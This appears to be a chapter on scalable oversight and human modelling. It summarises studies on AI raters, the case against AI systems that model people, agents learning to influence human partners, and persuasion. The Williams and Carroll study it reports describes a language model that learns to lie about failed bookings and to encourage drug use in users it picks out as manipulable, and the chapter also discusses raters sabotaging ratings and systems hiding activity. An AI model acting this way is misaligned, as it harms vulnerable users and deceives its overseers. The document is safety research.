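AI systems already rate other AI systems' work, and on some tasks they do it better than the average person. Human ratings can still help developers who know which cases people are likely to get right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their judgements with labels from high-quality human raters.

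The AI rater searched the web, chose evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of runs that gave this verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences, people gave the verdict instead.

| Method | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
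| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people deciding uncertain cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The best rule would send a sentence to people whenever they are more likely than the AI rater to be right about it. Jain and colleagues had no separate model of when people are right, so they used the AI rater's confidence instead. This worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI rater's on sentences that were hard for the AI rater. The gain over the AI rater alone was small but statistically significant (p = .012). Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

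### When AI help misleads

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group. Some groups saw only search results, with or without selected quotations. Others also saw the AI rater's reasoning, verdict, confidence or a combination of these.

Search results with quotations gave the best balance. When the AI rater's verdict was correct, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, but this difference was not significant.

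People who also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict did even better when the rater was right (86%), but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. An overseer who mostly repeats the AI rater's verdict adds little, especially on cases chosen because the rater is unreliable on them.

One group saw a simple form of debate, with a complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate didn't help people, even when the AI rater's own verdict was correct, but it didn't mislead them either. People did significantly worse with the debate than with search results and quotations (p = .003).

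This is a weak test of debate as a method of oversight. The two sides couldn't reply to each other, unlike the debaters in the passport example, and the AI model hadn't been trained to argue for both answers. The debate was also twice as long as the next longest form of help, so many people may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

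The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall improvement on uncertain sentences had a p-value of .023, but the researchers were comparing nine kinds of help, so one p-value that low could easily be luck. A follow-up found a clearer benefit, and its majority votes produced the 91.3% in the table. But the researchers opened it to everyone who had already taken part, so practice may explain some of the gain.

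A third round of experiments, with about 470 people in each, supports that suspicion. People working alone judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Search results with quotations no longer gave a significant benefit on the uncertain sentences (p = .647). Seeing the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than working alone (p = .004).

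Leaving the uncertain sentences to people still helped in this round, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. But a rule for when to trust people, or how to help them, depends on their skill, so it goes out of date as they learn.

### Could a prediction replace the committee?

If a model of people is good enough, asking them anything may seem unnecessary. Suppose a committee has to approve every important plan that an AI system makes. The committee is a physical system, so a capable enough AI system could predict its vote on each plan and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is right, an actual meeting adds nothing, and it might even do harm, because real committee members can be manipulated.

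Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved. Human values change, and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. A capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings.

People are also the source of information about human values, in the sense that a plan can't be in line with those values if no one would endorse it, even after careful thought. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because a correct prediction of what people would endorse is correct whether or not they meet, and it could in principle account for changes in their values.

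The stronger reply is that checking whether the predictions are correct requires real verdicts. Suppose the developers hold 300 real meetings on randomly chosen plans, and the prediction matches the vote every time. They can then be about 95% confident that the error rate for plans of that kind is below 1%. They have learned much less about new kinds of plans, where mistakes are most likely and perhaps most harmful.

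It is also unclear which committee the AI system should predict, because people's conclusions can depend on what they have read, how someone frames the arguments and how long they have to think. Members of a real committee are subject to the same influences, but they can ask for more information or object to how the question was put. The model can predict these requests and objections only if it covers how people deliberate as well as how they vote. One alternative is to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency, but developers would still have to decide which inconsistencies to ignore.

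Predicted verdicts with regular spot checks seem reasonable for routine decisions, and a reward model already provides more or less that. I think the case for a real committee is much stronger for new and important decisions. People may also want to make some decisions themselves, however well someone can predict them, and an accurate prediction doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them.

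## Is it safe to build systems that predict people well?

If an AI system can predict which plans a committee would approve, it can also find bad plans that the committee would approve. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give several reasons to worry about this and call for more research on advanced AI systems that don't model people. They count anything learned from people's choices, statements or approval as a human model, so their concern covers assistance games, iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.

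### The case against modelling people

Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and the experts who review the plan like it. If the AI knows a lot about transport but little about people, their approval is good evidence that the plan is sound, because the AI could not have tailored it to impress them. If the AI has also learned what people approve of, it may have designed the plan to win their approval, so the experts' judgement is no longer an independent check.

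For example, suppose half of the system's plans are good and reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad plans, an approved plan is good 90% of the time. If the system has learned to make bad plans convincing and reviewers approve 80% of the bad plans, an approved plan is good only 53% of the time.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old papers, whose score is then a weaker measure of how well they know the subject. They concede that some of the problem remains without human models. Developers who keep rebuilding a system until its plans pass review are also selecting for plans that fool them, though they do this far less often than a training process that optimises against a human model.

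Models of people could also make programming errors more dangerous. If developers accidentally reverse the sign of the objective, a system with an accurate model of human values might pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas a system built to solve puzzles would only fail at puzzles. A good model of human psychology would help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate people. And if a system protects what people value, outsiders can threaten those things to control it. More speculatively, a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer or act on goals of its own.

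By 2021, Garrabrant thought a different reason for avoiding systems that model people was the strongest. Developers may eventually be able to look inside a system and tell whether it is reasoning about physics or about people, but he thought it would be much harder to tell whether a system that reasons about people is trying to help them or manipulate them. If a system doesn't need to reason about people, developers can forbid it from doing so.

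The alternative is to build systems for technical work, such as proving theorems or designing materials atom by atom. Developers would make them safe with methods that don't depend on human preferences, such as containment, precise specifications and limits on side effects. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that this approach is difficult. A transit system has to suit its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its author. It is also unclear how to turn a vague request into a precise specification without a model of what people mean. Kumar and Garrabrant present the approach as a neglected option and don't claim their arguments settle the matter.

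### Shah's replies

In a 2021 discussion of the proposal with Garrabrant, Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and much less on who provides the training feedback. For example, developers could use iterated amplification to build a physics system that knows little about people.

Garrabrant pointed out that people in such a scheme judge how the system reasons as well as its answers, and those judgements reveal a lot about people. Shah agreed, and guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold in physics, a number he said he had made up. In sales or marketing, where the task already requires a model of humans, it might add 1%.

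Without that feedback, though, a system can't learn from people how to reason. It has to discover how through something like evolution, and may end up with methods that nobody understands. Shah expected learning from people to usually be much easier. He cited the protein predictor AlphaFold as an example of technical work that doesn't need human models, but he would bet against developing general scientific reasoning without them.

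Shah also stood by his earlier comments on the essay, in which he argued that a system needs enough information to pick out the behaviour people want from everything it could do. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits, since each bit halves the possibilities, and a rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few. A system with enough information to be very useful therefore understands people well, whatever its design. Developers who refuse to build such systems will have less useful ones, so Shah thought refusing would matter mainly if one group was far ahead or the whole world agreed to hold back.

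The safety benefit might not last either. Shah thought a technical system would be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people. A far more capable system that sought resources would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

Shah and Garrabrant still disagreed about how well oversight can work. Shah was fairly optimistic, and considered iterated amplification more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant thought researchers should study both approaches, because the risks of the technical route were different enough and had received so little attention. He didn't claim that this route was likely to work, or even safer overall. Shah favoured steering AI systems towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he saw this as mostly separate from technical research.

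Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in generated virtual environments would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since built general-purpose chatbots from human text, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to them every week. Even a physics assistant based on such a model has learned a great deal about people, so its developers can't rely on it lacking human models. Developers can still build specialised systems like AlphaFold. For systems based on language models, they can decide what behaviour to reward, what the system learns about each user and what it is allowed to do.

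### Influencing a cook

An agent that can predict how its partner will react can also plan to change what the partner does. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to influence their partners in Overcooked using only recordings of people playing together, with no simulator.

Their method estimates the value of an action as

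Q(s, a) = reward + γ · (value of the next state)

One recording may show a player putting a plate on a counter by mistake, while another shows a player picking up a nearby plate and serving a soup. The method learns from the second recording that a plate next to the partner is valuable, and from the first how to put one there. If a delivery worth 40 points usually comes ten steps later and the discount factor γ is 0.99, putting the plate there is worth about 36 points, even if nobody in the recordings did it for that reason. The method also lowers its estimates for actions that don't appear in the recordings, so the agent is less likely to rely on successes that the data don't support.

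The researchers changed the scoring so that people following the ordinary rules would play poorly. Soups were worth double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered them, and in another if they were made only from tomatoes. The training data were recordings of 20 games under the ordinary rules and five in which one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients to counters. Ten people played 30 games with each agent in each kitchen. The new agent scored higher on average than behaviour cloning and fictitious co-play. In one game, it left a plate near a person, who dropped an onion and served the soup. The researchers checked that the recordings did not contain this tactic.

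In a second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from the last few steps. It learned to block the way to the onions until the person headed for the tomatoes, and then return to its own work. When the partner was a program that always chose onions, this agent did no better than the other agents, so its advantage with people probably came from changing their behavior.

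Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which they take as a sign of lasting influence. This is weaker evidence, because no team can deliver anything until the first soup has cooked. The study shows that an agent can learn to influence a partner, but with only ten people, it provides little evidence of how strong or lasting the effect is.

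Moving a plate closer is harmless if the person also wants more points. But the agent would use the same method to pursue a reward that was bad for the person, and Hong and colleagues warn about this.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a harmful reward of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users and then learned from the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

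In the four kinds of conversation, simulated users asked for help with a personal problem such as gambling, advice on trying something risky, a booking, or a view on politics. The users sometimes rewarded bad behaviour. For example, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give the assistant a poor rating if it mentioned an error.

Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the users with personal problems "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The assistant learned to recognise these users from notes about their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

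Suppose 98% of users give positive ratings to good advice and the other 2% give them to harmful encouragement. An assistant that always gives good advice gets a positive rating 98% of the time, while one that gives each group what it likes gets a positive rating every time. Even though nobody asked for it, training on these ratings rewards the assistant for learning which users are easy to manipulate.

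The safeguards worked poorly:

- Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm.
- Another language model removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.
- Standard tests for toxicity and for telling users what they want to hear often showed no change. With 2% gameable users, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour.

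When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. This supports Garrabrant's worry that an agent may find it hard to tell whether it is helping or manipulating someone. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

The researchers designed the users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It also used small models from 2024. But the result doesn't depend on there being many such people, and a system with more information about its users could target those people more precisely. Paid raters are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it. Paid raters cost more than user feedback, though, and a model can still learn tricks that work on most of them.

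### Persuasion without a detailed model of the listener

AI systems can already change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows the average shift in percentage points, compared with a non-political chat.

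| Human persuader | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

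These results don't show that the AI systems used an explicit human model. The researchers had told the systems to persuade by providing information, and the systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the systems to about 51 words per message and made them wait as long as a person would, they did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Their lead therefore seems to come from how much information they can supply and how fast. The systems may still have adapted to each listener's replies, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

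Keeping personal data away from a chatbot could make targeting harder, but probably wouldn't remove this kind of persuasive power. Limiting the length and speed of replies might remove it, but would also make the assistant less useful. Persuading people with accurate information can also be good for them. The main results cover agreement and donations, so they don't show whether people ended up better informed.

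### Whose preferences should an assistant serve?

Even a well-meaning assistant faces a problem if it can change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food anyway. The assistant could also talk her out of her health worries, after which she would be truly satisfied with the fast food, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

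They represent a person's state of mind at step t, including preferences and beliefs, by θ_t, which can change in response to the assistant's actions. One option is to judge each step by what the person wants at the time:

Σ_t R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)

Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He values the first one at -100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the system gets the highest total score by converting him and continuing to show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

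Another option is to judge every step by the person's initial preferences, θ_0. This protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

Whether the system's influence is legitimate depends on facts that the reward numbers don't include. The mathematics would be the same if the system were encouraging Bob to take up exercise that he dislikes at first and later enjoys, so a designer can't use the rewards alone to justify ignoring the conspiracy theorist's preferences.

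Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious problem with each. Some still reward influence that people wouldn't want. Others are so cautious that in many situations the assistant can't act at all, even to help someone change for the better. Planning over a shorter period removes some reasons to influence people but can create others. Assistance games usually assume that the person's goal never changes, so they don't specify whether the assistant should follow the person's earlier goal or the later one.

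The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Alice's assistant could remind her of her earlier request and then order the food if she still wants it. The reminder also influences her, but in a way that both the earlier and the later Alice could probably accept.
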